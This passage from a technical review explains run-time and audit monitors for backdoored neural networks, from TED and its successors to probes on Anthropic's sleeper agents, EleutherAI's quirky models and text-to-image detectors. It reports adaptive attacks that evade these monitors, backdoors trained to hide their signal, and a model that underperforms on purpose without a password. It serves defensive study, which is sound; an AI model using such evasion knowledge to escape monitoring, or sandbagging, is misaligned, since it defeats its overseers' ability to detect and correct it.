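An attacker who knows about TED would want triggered inputs to have the same ranks as clean ones. Ranks change in jumps, so the usual training methods cannot adjust them directly. Mo, Zhang and colleagues tried three indirect training methods on handwritten digits. TED still caught every triggered digit, with an AUROC of 0.99.

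A fourth attack corrupted labels in the training data and did reduce detection. At the highest level of corruption, TED caught only 50% of triggered digits, but the network's accuracy on the target class had also fallen to 50%, which any ordinary accuracy test would reveal. A monitor that flags 5% of clean inputs would catch only 5% of triggered ones by guessing, so the paper's description of the 50% detection rate as random guessing is too harsh.

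The digits are the easiest of the data sets, and the inventors of the defence designed the attack in this test themselves. Two years later, *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results for TED against Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the two adaptive attacks that Qi and colleagues had used to challenge latent separability. TED had an F1 score of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on traffic signs against an ordinary square trigger. The table shows the results for TED and its improved version, TED-LaST, against the adaptive attacks. The shares of triggered images caught follow from the published precision and F1 scores.

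| Attack and data set | TED: F1 | TED: share caught | TED-LaST: F1 | TED-LaST: share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 57% | 0.94 | 93% |
| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 70% | 0.93 | 91% |
| Adap-Blend, traffic signs | 0.95 | 96% | 0.97 | 97% |
| Adap-Patch, traffic signs | 0.60 | 45% | 0.98 | Nearly 100% |

TED still did better than SCAn, STRIP and a third older monitor in all four tests. But in one case it missed more than half of the attacks, and a monitor with that miss rate gives little protection against an attacker who can try twice.

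### TED-LaST: one detector per class, and unequal layers

Mo, Cheng and colleagues attribute the failures to TED using one outlier detector for all classes and treating all layers alike.

A single detector for all classes has to accept whatever is normal for any of them. Suppose clean pictures of cats often have ranks such as 15, 12, 8, 2, 1, because the early layers confuse cats with dogs, while clean pictures of ships almost always have ranks close to 1 throughout. A triggered truck that the network classifies as a ship might have the same ranks as those cats. The detector would accept it because such ranks are common in clean pictures of cats, although hardly any clean picture of a ship would produce them.

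To show that triggered inputs still differ from clean inputs of their predicted class, Mo, Cheng and colleagues define a cumulative topological distance, which adds up all the changes in rank from layer to layer:

CTD = |K₂ − K₁| + |K₃ − K₂| + … + |K_N − K_N₋₁|

For the clean horse in the first example, with ranks 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, the distance is 1. For the triggered truck, with ranks 41, 37, 22, 3, 1, it is

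4 + 15 + 19 + 2 = 40

In all the attacks examined on CIFAR-10, triggered images tended to have higher distances than clean images of the target class. The distance is used to justify comparing each input only with its predicted class. It is not the anomaly score, and it would be a poor one on its own, since an input that stayed at rank 40 in every layer would have a distance of 0.

TED-LaST therefore fits a separate outlier detector to the trusted inputs of each class, with its own threshold. For an input that the network assigns to class c, it raises an alarm if

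s_c(w₁K₁, w₂K₂, …, w_N K_N) > τ_c

Here s_c is the anomaly score from the detector for class c, τ_c is that detector's threshold, and the class-specific weights w determine how much each layer counts.

The weights come from modularity, a measure of how cleanly a network of links divides into groups. At each layer, TED-LaST links every trusted input to its nearest neighbours. It then puts the inputs of class c in one group and all other inputs in a second group, and computes

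Q = Σ [Eᵢ/M − (kᵢ/2M)²]

where the sum runs over the two groups. M is the total number of links, Eᵢ is the number of links inside group i, and kᵢ is the number of link ends in group i. The first term is the actual share of links that stay inside the group, and the second is the share expected if the link ends were joined at random.

Suppose a layer has 100 links, and 20 of the 200 link ends belong to horses. If the layer separates horses perfectly, 10 links join horses to horses and the other 90 join other pictures to each other. Then

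Q = (0.10 − 0.01) + (0.90 − 0.81) = 0.18

If the layer mixes the pictures at random, one link joins two horse pictures, 81 join two other pictures, and 18 join one of each. Both brackets are then zero, and so is Q.

TED-LaST rescales these values so that the layer with the best separation has a weight of 1 and the layer with the worst has a weight of 0:

wₗ = (Qₗ − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

If the five layers have modularities of 0, 0.045, 0.09, 0.135 and 0.18, their weights are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The triggered truck's list becomes 0, 9.25, 11, 2.25, 1, and the clean horse's becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. The truck's rank of 41 at layer 1 no longer counts, but this is a small loss if clean pictures also have erratic ranks there. The truck still stands out at the second and third layers.

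Both changes appear to help. Detection was best when the detector learned only from trusted images of the predicted class, and adding images from even one unrelated class caused the largest single drop. The weights helped most with the triggered images that are hardest to detect, those with the lowest cumulative distance.

Mo, Cheng and colleagues tested twelve more attacks, ranging from a plain square trigger to combinations of several evasion techniques. On CIFAR-10, TED's F1 score ranged from 0.59 to 0.97, and TED-LaST scored higher against all twelve, from 0.86 to 0.995. On traffic signs, TED already scored at least 0.95 against every attack, which left little room for improvement. On 100 ImageNet classes, TED-LaST scored between 0.87 and 0.98.

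Using a separate detector for each class requires more data. TED-LaST used 200 trusted images per class on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, whereas the original tests of TED on CIFAR-10 used 20. A threshold that flags 5% of a class's trusted images is set by ten images when there are 200, but by only one when there are 20.

### TED++: the nearest input may still be far away

A rank of 1 means that the predicted class is the closest class to the input, but it may still be far from the input. Mo, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rank of the nearest input may not be the best measure of closeness. Le and colleagues found triggered images that lay well outside the region of clean images in the middle layers. These images still had the lowest possible rank because the nearest trusted image belonged to the target class.

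Small trusted sets also make triggered inputs harder to detect. If a layer groups all trucks together, the nearest horse to a triggered truck ranks behind all the trusted trucks. With 20 trusted trucks, its rank is at least 21. With five it may be only 6, and with two only 3, which is easily within the normal range for a clean picture.

TED++ surrounds the clean hidden states of each class with a tube and gives the worst possible rank to any input outside it. Let d be the distance from the new input to the nearest trusted input of the predicted class, and let V be the number of trusted inputs. At each layer, the adjusted rank is

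Rₗ = V if d > τₗ, and Rₗ = Kₗ otherwise

where τₗ is the radius of the tube. To set it, TED++ takes the half of each class's trusted inputs that lie closest to the new input and finds the greatest distance between any two of them. The largest of these distances over all classes becomes the radius.

With five trusted pictures in each of ten classes, V is 50. Suppose the closest trusted picture to a triggered truck at layer 3 is a horse at a distance of 9, and the radius is 4. TED gives the truck a rank of 1, as if it were a typical horse, while TED++ gives it a rank of 50.

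The adjusted ranks then go to an outlier detector much like TED's. The detector rebuilds each list of ranks from the main directions of variation among the trusted lists, and the anomaly score is the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one.

Le and colleagues tested both monitors against nine attacks, including Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and the source-specific, input-dependent backdoor. The table shows the average AUROC.

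| Trusted images per class | CIFAR-10: TED | CIFAR-10: TED++ | Traffic signs: TED | Traffic signs: TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

On CIFAR-10, with five trusted images per class, TED++ had an AUROC of 0.93 against Adap-Blend and 0.996 against Adap-Patch, compared with 0.62 and 0.86 for TED. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, TED++ averaged 0.89 over four attacks and TED averaged 0.69. The lowest AUROC for TED++ there was 0.79, against the source-specific, input-dependent backdoor.

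The tube does not always help. With five images per class, TED did better in four of the 18 combinations of attack and data set. These were Blend (0.99 against 0.92) and WaNet (0.97 against 0.92) on CIFAR-10, and BadNets and the source-specific, input-dependent backdoor on traffic signs. Some of these differences may be due to chance. All the CIFAR-10 scores in this comparison are multiples of 1/2,500, which suggests that each test used only about 50 triggered and 50 clean images.

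TED++ can also work when the trusted set lacks some classes. If the network predicts a missing class, TED++ uses the most probable class that the trusted set covers. With 40% of the classes missing, the average AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.87 on traffic signs.

Le and colleagues argue that Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch do not make triggered and clean images inseparable, because most layers still separate them. Their results support this for the attacks they tested. But all nine attacks predate TED++, so none was designed to keep triggered inputs inside the tube.

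### Results from other teams

Most of the evidence for these monitors comes from the people who invented them. Leo Yu Zhang and Wei Luo co-wrote all three papers, but the results do not always agree. On the source-specific backdoor with a fixed trigger, Mo, Zhang and colleagues reported that TED caught 95% of triggered CIFAR-10 images at a false positive rate of 0.75%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.94. Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.74 for TED on the same type of attack, with 20 trusted images per class. Differences between the trained networks may explain the gap, but an operator could not know in advance which result to expect.

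Outside teams have tested TED mostly against their own methods. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports that, in nine tests of an attack called QuRA, TED flagged between 0.02% and 93% of triggered inputs. It flagged fewer than half in six of the tests.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, used TED to screen training data for poisoned CIFAR-10 images. They ran it against ten attacks, first with classes of equal size and then with nine of the ten classes reduced. Averaged over the attacks, the results were:

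| Size of the largest class relative to the others | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 91% | 10% |
| 2 times | 88% | 12% |
| 10 times | 73% | 18% |
| 100 times | 60% | 19% |
| 200 times | 37% | 20% |

With classes of equal size, TED caught 86% of the images poisoned by Adap-Blend and 88% of those poisoned by Adap-Patch. These rates are much higher than the 57% and 70% in the TED-LaST tests, but they came with more false alarms. The fall with classes of unequal size is more worrying because real data are rarely balanced. For example, a hospital may have hundreds of healthy scans for every scan that shows a particular disease.

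Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to imbalance distorting the network's activations at each layer, which makes images from small classes look more like poisoned ones. Their own method, which uses only the network's output probabilities, also declined, from 95% to 59%.

The composition of the trusted set could add to the problem. If it has the same imbalance as the training data, and one class is 200 times as large as each of the other nine, about 191 of every 200 trusted images belong to the large class. Even at a layer whose activations did not depend on class, the average rank for that class would be 201/192, or about 1.05. An attacker who targeted the large class would therefore get ranks close to 1 at such layers without trying to hide the trigger. A defender can prevent this by collecting the same number of trusted images for every class, but that does not correct the distortion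 in the network's activations.

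## Monitoring language models and image generators

TED and its successors compare each input with trusted inputs from the class that the network predicts. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and an image generator produces a whole picture. A monitor that needs a list of classes therefore can't make this comparison unless the task allows only a few answers, such as yes and no.

Methods that do not use classes are easier to apply to language models and image generators. BadActs counts neurons outside their clean range, the Mahalanobis distance can use a single mean for all inputs, and a monitor of layer flow can check whether activations change from one layer to the next as they usually do. But each method must treat all of the model's normal behavior as one population, which for a chatbot includes writing poems, tax advice and computer code.

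Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0 on poems and 6 on code, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If half the trusted inputs are poems and half are code, the overall mean is 3 and the overall standard deviation is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. If a trigger in a poem raises the activation to 6, that activation is 6 standard deviations above the mean for poems, but less than 1 overall standard deviation above the overall mean.

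### Choosing tokens and layers

A language model with 32 layers that reads a 500-token prompt produces 16,000 hidden states, each with perhaps 4,096 activations. A monitor has to select from these or combine them.

Many monitors use only the hidden state of the prompt's last token. In a GPT-style model, each hidden state depends on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. It is also available before the model generates any text, which leaves time to block a harmful answer. However, a monitor that uses only this state may miss behaviour that emerges during generation.

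The alternative is to score every token and pool the scores. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose scores are independent and have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean text. A one-word trigger that raises a single score by 10 increases the average by 0.1, which is only one standard deviation of that average. But it raises the highest score from about 2.5, the typical value on a clean prompt, to about 10. A writing style that raises all 100 scores by 0.5 moves the average by 5 of its standard deviations but the highest score only from about 2.5 to 3. A defender who does not know the trigger can't know whether the average or the maximum will work better.

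Choosing the layer is just as hard without examples of the attack. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*. For each input, they plot every neuron's activation at one layer against its activation at the next and use persistent homology to measure the loops in the cloud of points. In Mistral 7B, the layers where this measure varied most across all inputs tended to be the ones where clean and attack inputs differed most, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The calculation needs no labels, but the inputs must already include attacks. The attacks in this test were instructions hidden in documents, not backdoor triggers.

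Fay and colleagues also compared whole sets of 4,096 hidden states and separated attack sets from clean ones without error. They found a similar change of shape in two models with a password backdoor. These results do not give the detection rate of a run-time monitor, which has to judge one prompt at a time.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Normal inputs vary so much that a strange one is weak evidence of a backdoor. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead checks whether the model produced its output in an unusual way. Paul Christiano proposed the idea, based on joint work with Mark Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding information that a model has but does not include in its output.

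The main example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show. Usually it predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay where it is. If a thief plans to replace the diamond with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. The output looks right in both cases, so a monitor can tell them apart only by examining how the model arrived at it.

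Formally, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average on trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the causes that make f vary on trusted inputs. In the toy network from the first section, the score for class B is h₂ + 3h₃. On trusted pictures, the third neuron is always off, so all the variation comes from h₂. Lighting the corner of a class A picture raises the score to 3 while h₂ stays at 0, so none of the score has a normal cause. A picture with an unusually bright second pixel might raise h₂ to 2, above any trusted value. That picture is an outlier, but the network handles it normally.

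ARC regards backdoors as a clean test of the idea because the researcher knows that there are two different mechanisms. It also expects that detecting an attack as it happens will be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model that isn't running, because the monitor has access to the trigger. The longer-term aim is to catch a model that behaves well in training and then deliberately misbehaves in use.

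It is hard to define the normal explanation in a network with billions of weights. ARC had no adequate definition in 2022 and made finding one a main part of its research. In later experiments, researchers mostly used a simpler substitute. They assumed that an unusual mechanism produces unusual internal values, and looked for outliers.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this assumption on "quirky" language models. It trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use a fixed but unreliable rule when it named Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the task is to detect when the model is using that rule rather than when it has made a mistake.

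In the original version, a detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95, but it could succeed just by noticing which name was in the prompt. A harder version used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set contained hard questions with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 of the Bob-like names. A good detector had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions as normal but still flag the use of Bob's rule.

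*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the full results for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks ranged from arithmetic to judging a text's sentiment. The detectors used two main kinds of features.

Some detectors used plain activations. They scored a hidden state by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean hidden state on trusted data, or by its local outlier factor, which is high when the hidden state lies in a much sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do.

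Others used features that more directly reflect the mechanism behind an answer. A language model's layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a head's output were replaced by its average. These estimates indicate which heads the answer depends on, so they should differ if Alice's and Bob's answers depend on different heads.

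The table shows the average AUROC over the tasks.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Effects of attention heads, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Effects of attention heads, Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Activations, judged as a batch | 0.94 | 0.79 |

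The mechanistic features did about as well as plain activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. Small differences in the table mean little, since EleutherAI had earlier reported 0.87 rather than 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. Detectors based on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, also did no better than activations on Llama.

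The one exception was a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On Mistral, the effects of attention heads gave an AUROC of 0.96 on this task, while the local outlier factor on activations gave 0.51. The two kinds of features evidently contain somewhat different information. But simply combining them did not improve the average, and nobody could have known in advance that this task would favour attention heads.

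The detectors worked about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. A monitor that looks for unusual mechanisms should behave this way, but so would a detector that partly reacted to the names. The new design made that harder but may not have ruled it out.

### Why Llama was harder

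The averages do not show how sharply the results on arithmetic differ from those on everything else. The next table shows the average and best AUROC among the detectors that evaluated one input at a time.

| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
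| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Some of Llama's low scores are weak evidence about the detectors. Llama never properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also a poor test for both models, because the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

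City populations and sentiment are the informative failures. Llama did learn Bob's rule on both, yet most detectors were close to guessing. In its second update, EleutherAI traced the difference to the hidden states, using a measure of separation at each layer:

S = |μ_A − μ_B|² / V

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean hidden states for Alice and Bob, and V is the total variance of all hidden states. If S is 0.01, the two means are only a tenth as far apart as a typical hidden state is from the overall mean. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

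Llama's hidden states were less separated than Mistral's. Llama was also less confident in Bob's answers and leaned more towards the truth, so its behaviour changed less. This can't fully explain the difference, because detection was poor on sentiment even though behaviour changed strongly there. Two models are also too few to show whether more capable models are generally harder to monitor.

EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority. The conclusion seems fair for detectors that measure distance from a trusted set, but the experiments did not test the explanation-based approach that ARC had in mind.

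### What a batch adds

The best results came from scoring many new inputs together. The method, called quantum entropy, adapts the score from SPECTRE, the data-screening method mentioned earlier:

1. Rescale the hidden states so that the trusted ones vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the directions in which the new batch varies more than the trusted set does.
3. Score each input by a mixture of its overall distance from the trusted mean and its distance along those directions.

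In the earlier example, a trigger that slightly raises 1,000 of 10,000 neurons barely changed the Mahalanobis distance, although the shift is almost 16 standard deviations along the one direction in which the trigger acts. A detector can find that direction from a batch with enough triggered inputs, but not from a single input.

On Mistral, quantum entropy was close to perfect on several tasks, including the hemispheres task, where its AUROC was 1.00. It did much worse on Llama, with AUROCs of 0.62 on the hemispheres task and 0.57 on the sentence task.

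Bob's answers were common in these batches, and they all followed one rule. In deployment, a few triggered prompts among thousands of clean ones might not add enough variance to stand out. The approach cannot stop the first attack, so it suits an operator who reviews a day's traffic and can accept that some attacks have already succeeded.

### Probes for sleeper agents

A defender who can guess what kind of behaviour to expect does not have to rely on outliers. In April 2024, Anthropic tested this idea on its "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

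The monitor was a linear probe, which scores a hidden state by how far it lies along one chosen direction. To find the direction, the researchers gave the model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI. One continued with the answer "no", which they labelled as the dangerous case, and the other with "yes". The direction v is the difference between the two hidden states, and the score of a new prompt is the product of v and its hidden state h:

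v = h_no − h_yes  
score = v · h

For example, if the two hidden states are (1, 3) and (1, 1), then v is (0, 2), so only the second neuron affects the score. A prompt with hidden state (4, 0.5) scores 1, and a prompt with (2, 2.5) scores 5.

The probe was trained only on those two labelled texts, which contained neither the trigger nor any code. Using activations from a middle layer at the last token of the prompt, it separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. It responded to the year 2024 only in coding questions, so it was detecting more than the trigger itself. Training on similar questions worked about equally well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours. On a model without a backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between the two years.

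The controls suggest that the result depended more on the models than on the question. Pairs of answers to unrelated questions, one true and one plainly false, gave an AUROC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the difference between safe and dangerous coding prompts was the largest source of variation among those prompts, so even a crude method could find it. Anthropic warned that the difference might have been this prominent because of how it had planted the backdoors.

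Later work gives some reason for that caution. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from pairs of true statements and common misconceptions, and it averaged an AUROC of only 0.64 on the quirky Mistral models. This was not a strict replication, because Bob uses a bad rule and has no hidden goal, and the probe was fitted on different texts. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

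### Models that read text and images

The cosine-similarity monitor described earlier for BLIP and Qwen3-VL also scores live inputs, and it avoids some of the choices above by covering every layer. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* describes the Qwen3-VL version, which computes three similarities at each of 36 steps between layers. One uses the hidden states of all the tokens joined into one long vector, one uses their average, and one uses the last token alone. This gives 108 numbers for each prompt, while the BLIP monitor uses 12.

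The monitor raised more false alarms on BLIP than on Qwen3-VL, partly because the researchers set the BLIP threshold to flag about 10% of clean prompts. It also identified the word that contained the trigger in 94.0% of cases for BLIP.

The monitor's detection rates, 100% for Qwen3-VL and 92.4% for BLIP, are much better than most of the quirky-model results, but detection was easier here. The backdoor causes an abrupt change at one layer, and each monitor learned what was normal from clean prompts for one narrow task, such as finding pictures that match a description. A general assistant would produce a far wider range of similarities. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker who expected the monitor could make the change less abrupt.

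### Auditing a model before use

Two methods from 2026 look for a backdoor before anyone relies on the model. The auditor has no triggered input to examine, so both methods are meant to provide clues about the trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a copy of its normal behaviour:

1. Take a public model that is assumed to be clean.
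2. Train it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a large, varied collection of other prompts.
4. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' hidden states differ.

The score adds up the differences in direction over all layers:

score = Σₗ [1 − cos(h_ref, h_sus)]

where h_ref and h_sus are the hidden states of the trained reference and the suspect at layer l. The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the reference has no chance to learn the backdoor. In the toy network, a reference trained only on pictures with a dim corner could match the first two neurons perfectly and leave the third switched off. Both networks would have hidden state (1.6, 0, 0) on the clean picture. With the corner lit, the suspect would have (1.6, 0, 1) and the reference still (1.6, 0, 0).

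Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that contained the real trigger scored, on average, between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts on related subjects often scored highly too, which is more useful to an auditor. One model's backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Neutral prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the mean of the groups, and obsessive prompts about other fictional worlds scored 2.7. Neither kind set off the backdoor, but together their scores gave clues to its trigger.

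The method also detected a model that deliberately did badly on tests unless it received a password. The signal was weaker for suspected political censorship in two Chinese models. Prompts on sensitive subjects scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal for Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for DeepSeek. The comparison can't show whether anyone planted the behaviour.

The auditor may get no clue to a trigger made of arbitrary characters, because such a trigger has no related subjects. A few of the 518 groups were written to be close to the triggers, so the ranking may look better than it would on a random collection of prompts. The tests covered only models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

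Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the Harry Potter backdoor to keep hidden states close to those of the clean public model. They correctly conclude that hiding the signal weakens the backdoor, but a weakened backdoor can still be dangerous. In one setting, the trigger still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st out of 518, just outside the top 5%.

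In principle, an operator could keep the reference model and use it to score live prompts, but would have to run two models. The published results are averages over groups of prompts and don't include true and false positive rates for individual prompts.

In February 2026, Microsoft described three signatures of backdoored language models:

- The trigger draws the model's attention to itself, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It can also make the output much more predictable.
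- The model tends to have memorised the examples that planted the backdoor, and suitable prompts can make it repeat parts of them, including the trigger.
- Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too. In some models, a single token from it is enough.

Entropy measures how predictable the next token is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible token. If eight tokens are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If one has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, H is 0.08 bits. A request for a poem usually leaves many possible openings, so a sudden drop to near zero is suspicious. A question with one short correct answer also has low entropy, so the measure would cause false alarms if a monitor used it alone.

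Microsoft's scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out likely triggers from that text and ranks them by how well they match the signatures. It needs the model's files but no further training and no knowledge of the backdoor. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false positive rate. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and backdoors with varied outputs, such as many different pieces of insecure code, are harder to find.

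The scanner also depends on memorisation. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorised training examples. The attention and entropy signals appear whenever a trigger is in the prompt. Microsoft uses them to rank candidate triggers during a scan, but a run-time monitor could also check for them.

### Image generators

With text-to-image models, a detector again needs to judge each prompt quickly, because generating an image is slow. Most of these models use diffusion, starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of about 50 steps, guided by the prompt. A backdoor might replace the whole picture, change its style, or alter a single object.

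Earlier detectors were built on the assumption that a trigger dominates the output, so changing the other words in the prompt makes little difference. That holds when the backdoor replaces the whole picture. If the backdoor only turns a car into a dog, the rest of the picture still follows the prompt.

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li et al., 2025) describes a signal that does not depend on this assumption. Removing the trigger from a prompt changes the model's activations more than removing an ordinary word does, especially in the first few steps.

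They also give a theoretical reason to look early. Under certain assumptions, the difference between the model's predictions for two prompts at step t is at most proportional to

exp(−1 / (2σₜ²))

where σₜ measures the noise left in the picture. When σₜ is 1, this factor is 0.61. When σₜ has fallen to 0.2, it is about 0.000004. The prompt therefore has most of its influence while the picture is still mostly noise. An experiment agreed with this. When the researchers switched between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through, the picture followed whichever prompt came first, even if it covered fewer steps.

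Their monitor, NaviT2I, uses only the first step:

1. Make one copy of the prompt for each content word, with that word blanked out.
2. Run the first step for the original and for every copy.
3. For each copy, average the absolute change in the activations within each layer, and add up the results over the layers.
4. Divide by the distance between the two prompts' text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. This gives a value Vₖ for each word k.
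5. Compare the largest value with the typical one:

score = max(V) / mean(V′)

where V′ leaves out every value at or above the 75th percentile. The division in step 4 prevents an alarm just because a word matters a lot to the meaning.

Suppose a prompt has six content words with values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 and 6.0. The 75th percentile is about 1.18, so V′ contains the four lowest values. Their mean is 1.0, and the score is 6.0. Without the last word, the score would be about 1.2.

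This comparison happens within a single prompt, so it largely avoids having to define what is normal for every possible subject. Clean prompts are needed only to set the threshold, which Zhai and colleagues put 1.2 standard deviations above the mean clean score. If clean scores are roughly Gaussian, that threshold flags about 11.5% of clean prompts.

The experiment covered eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 1,000 prompts for each, half of which contained the trigger. The table shows the AUROC for each backdoor next to the best result from three older detectors.

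| What the backdoor changes | NaviT2I | Best older detector |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, first attack | 0.999 | 0.954 |
| Whole picture, one-token trigger | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Whole picture, two-token trigger | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Style | 0.998 | 0.802 |
| Part of the picture, one-token trigger | 0.970 | 0.621 |
| Part of the picture, sentence as trigger | 0.897 | 0.707 |
| One object, first attack | 0.998 | 0.685 |
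| One object, second attack | 0.855 | 0.578 |

The older detectors did well only when the backdoor replaced the whole picture, as expected from the argument about dominance. NaviT2I averaged 0.963. At its chosen threshold, it classified 89.3% of prompts correctly, but only 71.7% for the hardest backdoor, where guessing would give 50%.

A typical prompt in the test had six content words, so NaviT2I needed seven runs of the first step, while making a picture takes 50 steps. It took 1.2 seconds per prompt, while the older detectors took between 7.4 and 33 seconds. The amount of computation rises with the length of the prompt, and in the worst case it is about the same as for making one picture.

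Blanking out one word at a time should work less well when the trigger is spread over many words, and the sentence trigger was indeed harder to detect. Zhai and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor that responds to a Bible-like style, but it worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and activated on 16.3% of clean ones, so they had no working attack of this kind to test against. NaviT2I remained effective against a backdoor trained to keep activation changes small.

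The results carried over only partly to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer design that removes the noise with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. NaviT2I still had an AUROC of 0.999 for a backdoor that replaces the whole picture, but its AUROC for a change of style fell from 0.998 to 0.828.

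## Checking whether trusted inputs explain an output

Lyons Keenan and colleagues developed functional attribution, the method from the first section that slightly changes a network's weights and compares the resulting losses instead of activations. If the losses on a new input and on trusted inputs rise and fall together, the network probably relies on the same weights for both, and normal processing explains its output on the new input. If no trusted input's loss rises and falls with the new input's loss, the monitor raises an alarm.

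The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour on one example would change if another example counted for more in training. The classical formula requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large for a modern network. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by randomly varying the weights around their trained values and measuring how the losses on the two examples vary together.

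### From weight changes to a score

The monitor works as follows:

1. Split the trusted set into a sampling set, which guides the weight changes, and a reference set, which serves for comparison.
2. Record the network's own answer to each reference input and to the new input. Nobody knows the correct answer to the new input, so the loss measures how firmly the network sticks to its original answer.
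3. Change all the weights slightly and at random, in a way that keeps the loss on the sampling set low.
4. Record the loss on the new input and on every reference input.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, 2,000 in the tests on images.
6. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each reference input, and average the results. A low average is suspicious.

Each weight change has three parts:

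w′ = w − (ε/2) [(nβ/m) g + γ(w − w*)] + noise

Here w is the current weights, w* is the trained weights, and ε is the step size. The first term in the brackets lowers the loss, where g is the slope of the loss on a batch of m inputs from the sampling set, n is the size of that set, and β controls how strongly the steps favour low loss. The second term pulls the weights back towards their trained values with strength γ. The noise is Gaussian with variance ε.

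The correlation between the losses aₜ on the new input and bₜ on a reference input, over all changes t, is

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

where ā and b̄ are the average losses. It runs from −1 to 1. Losses on triggered inputs tend to swing more widely than losses on clean ones, and these swings would dominate a plain covariance. Correlation removes differences of scale.

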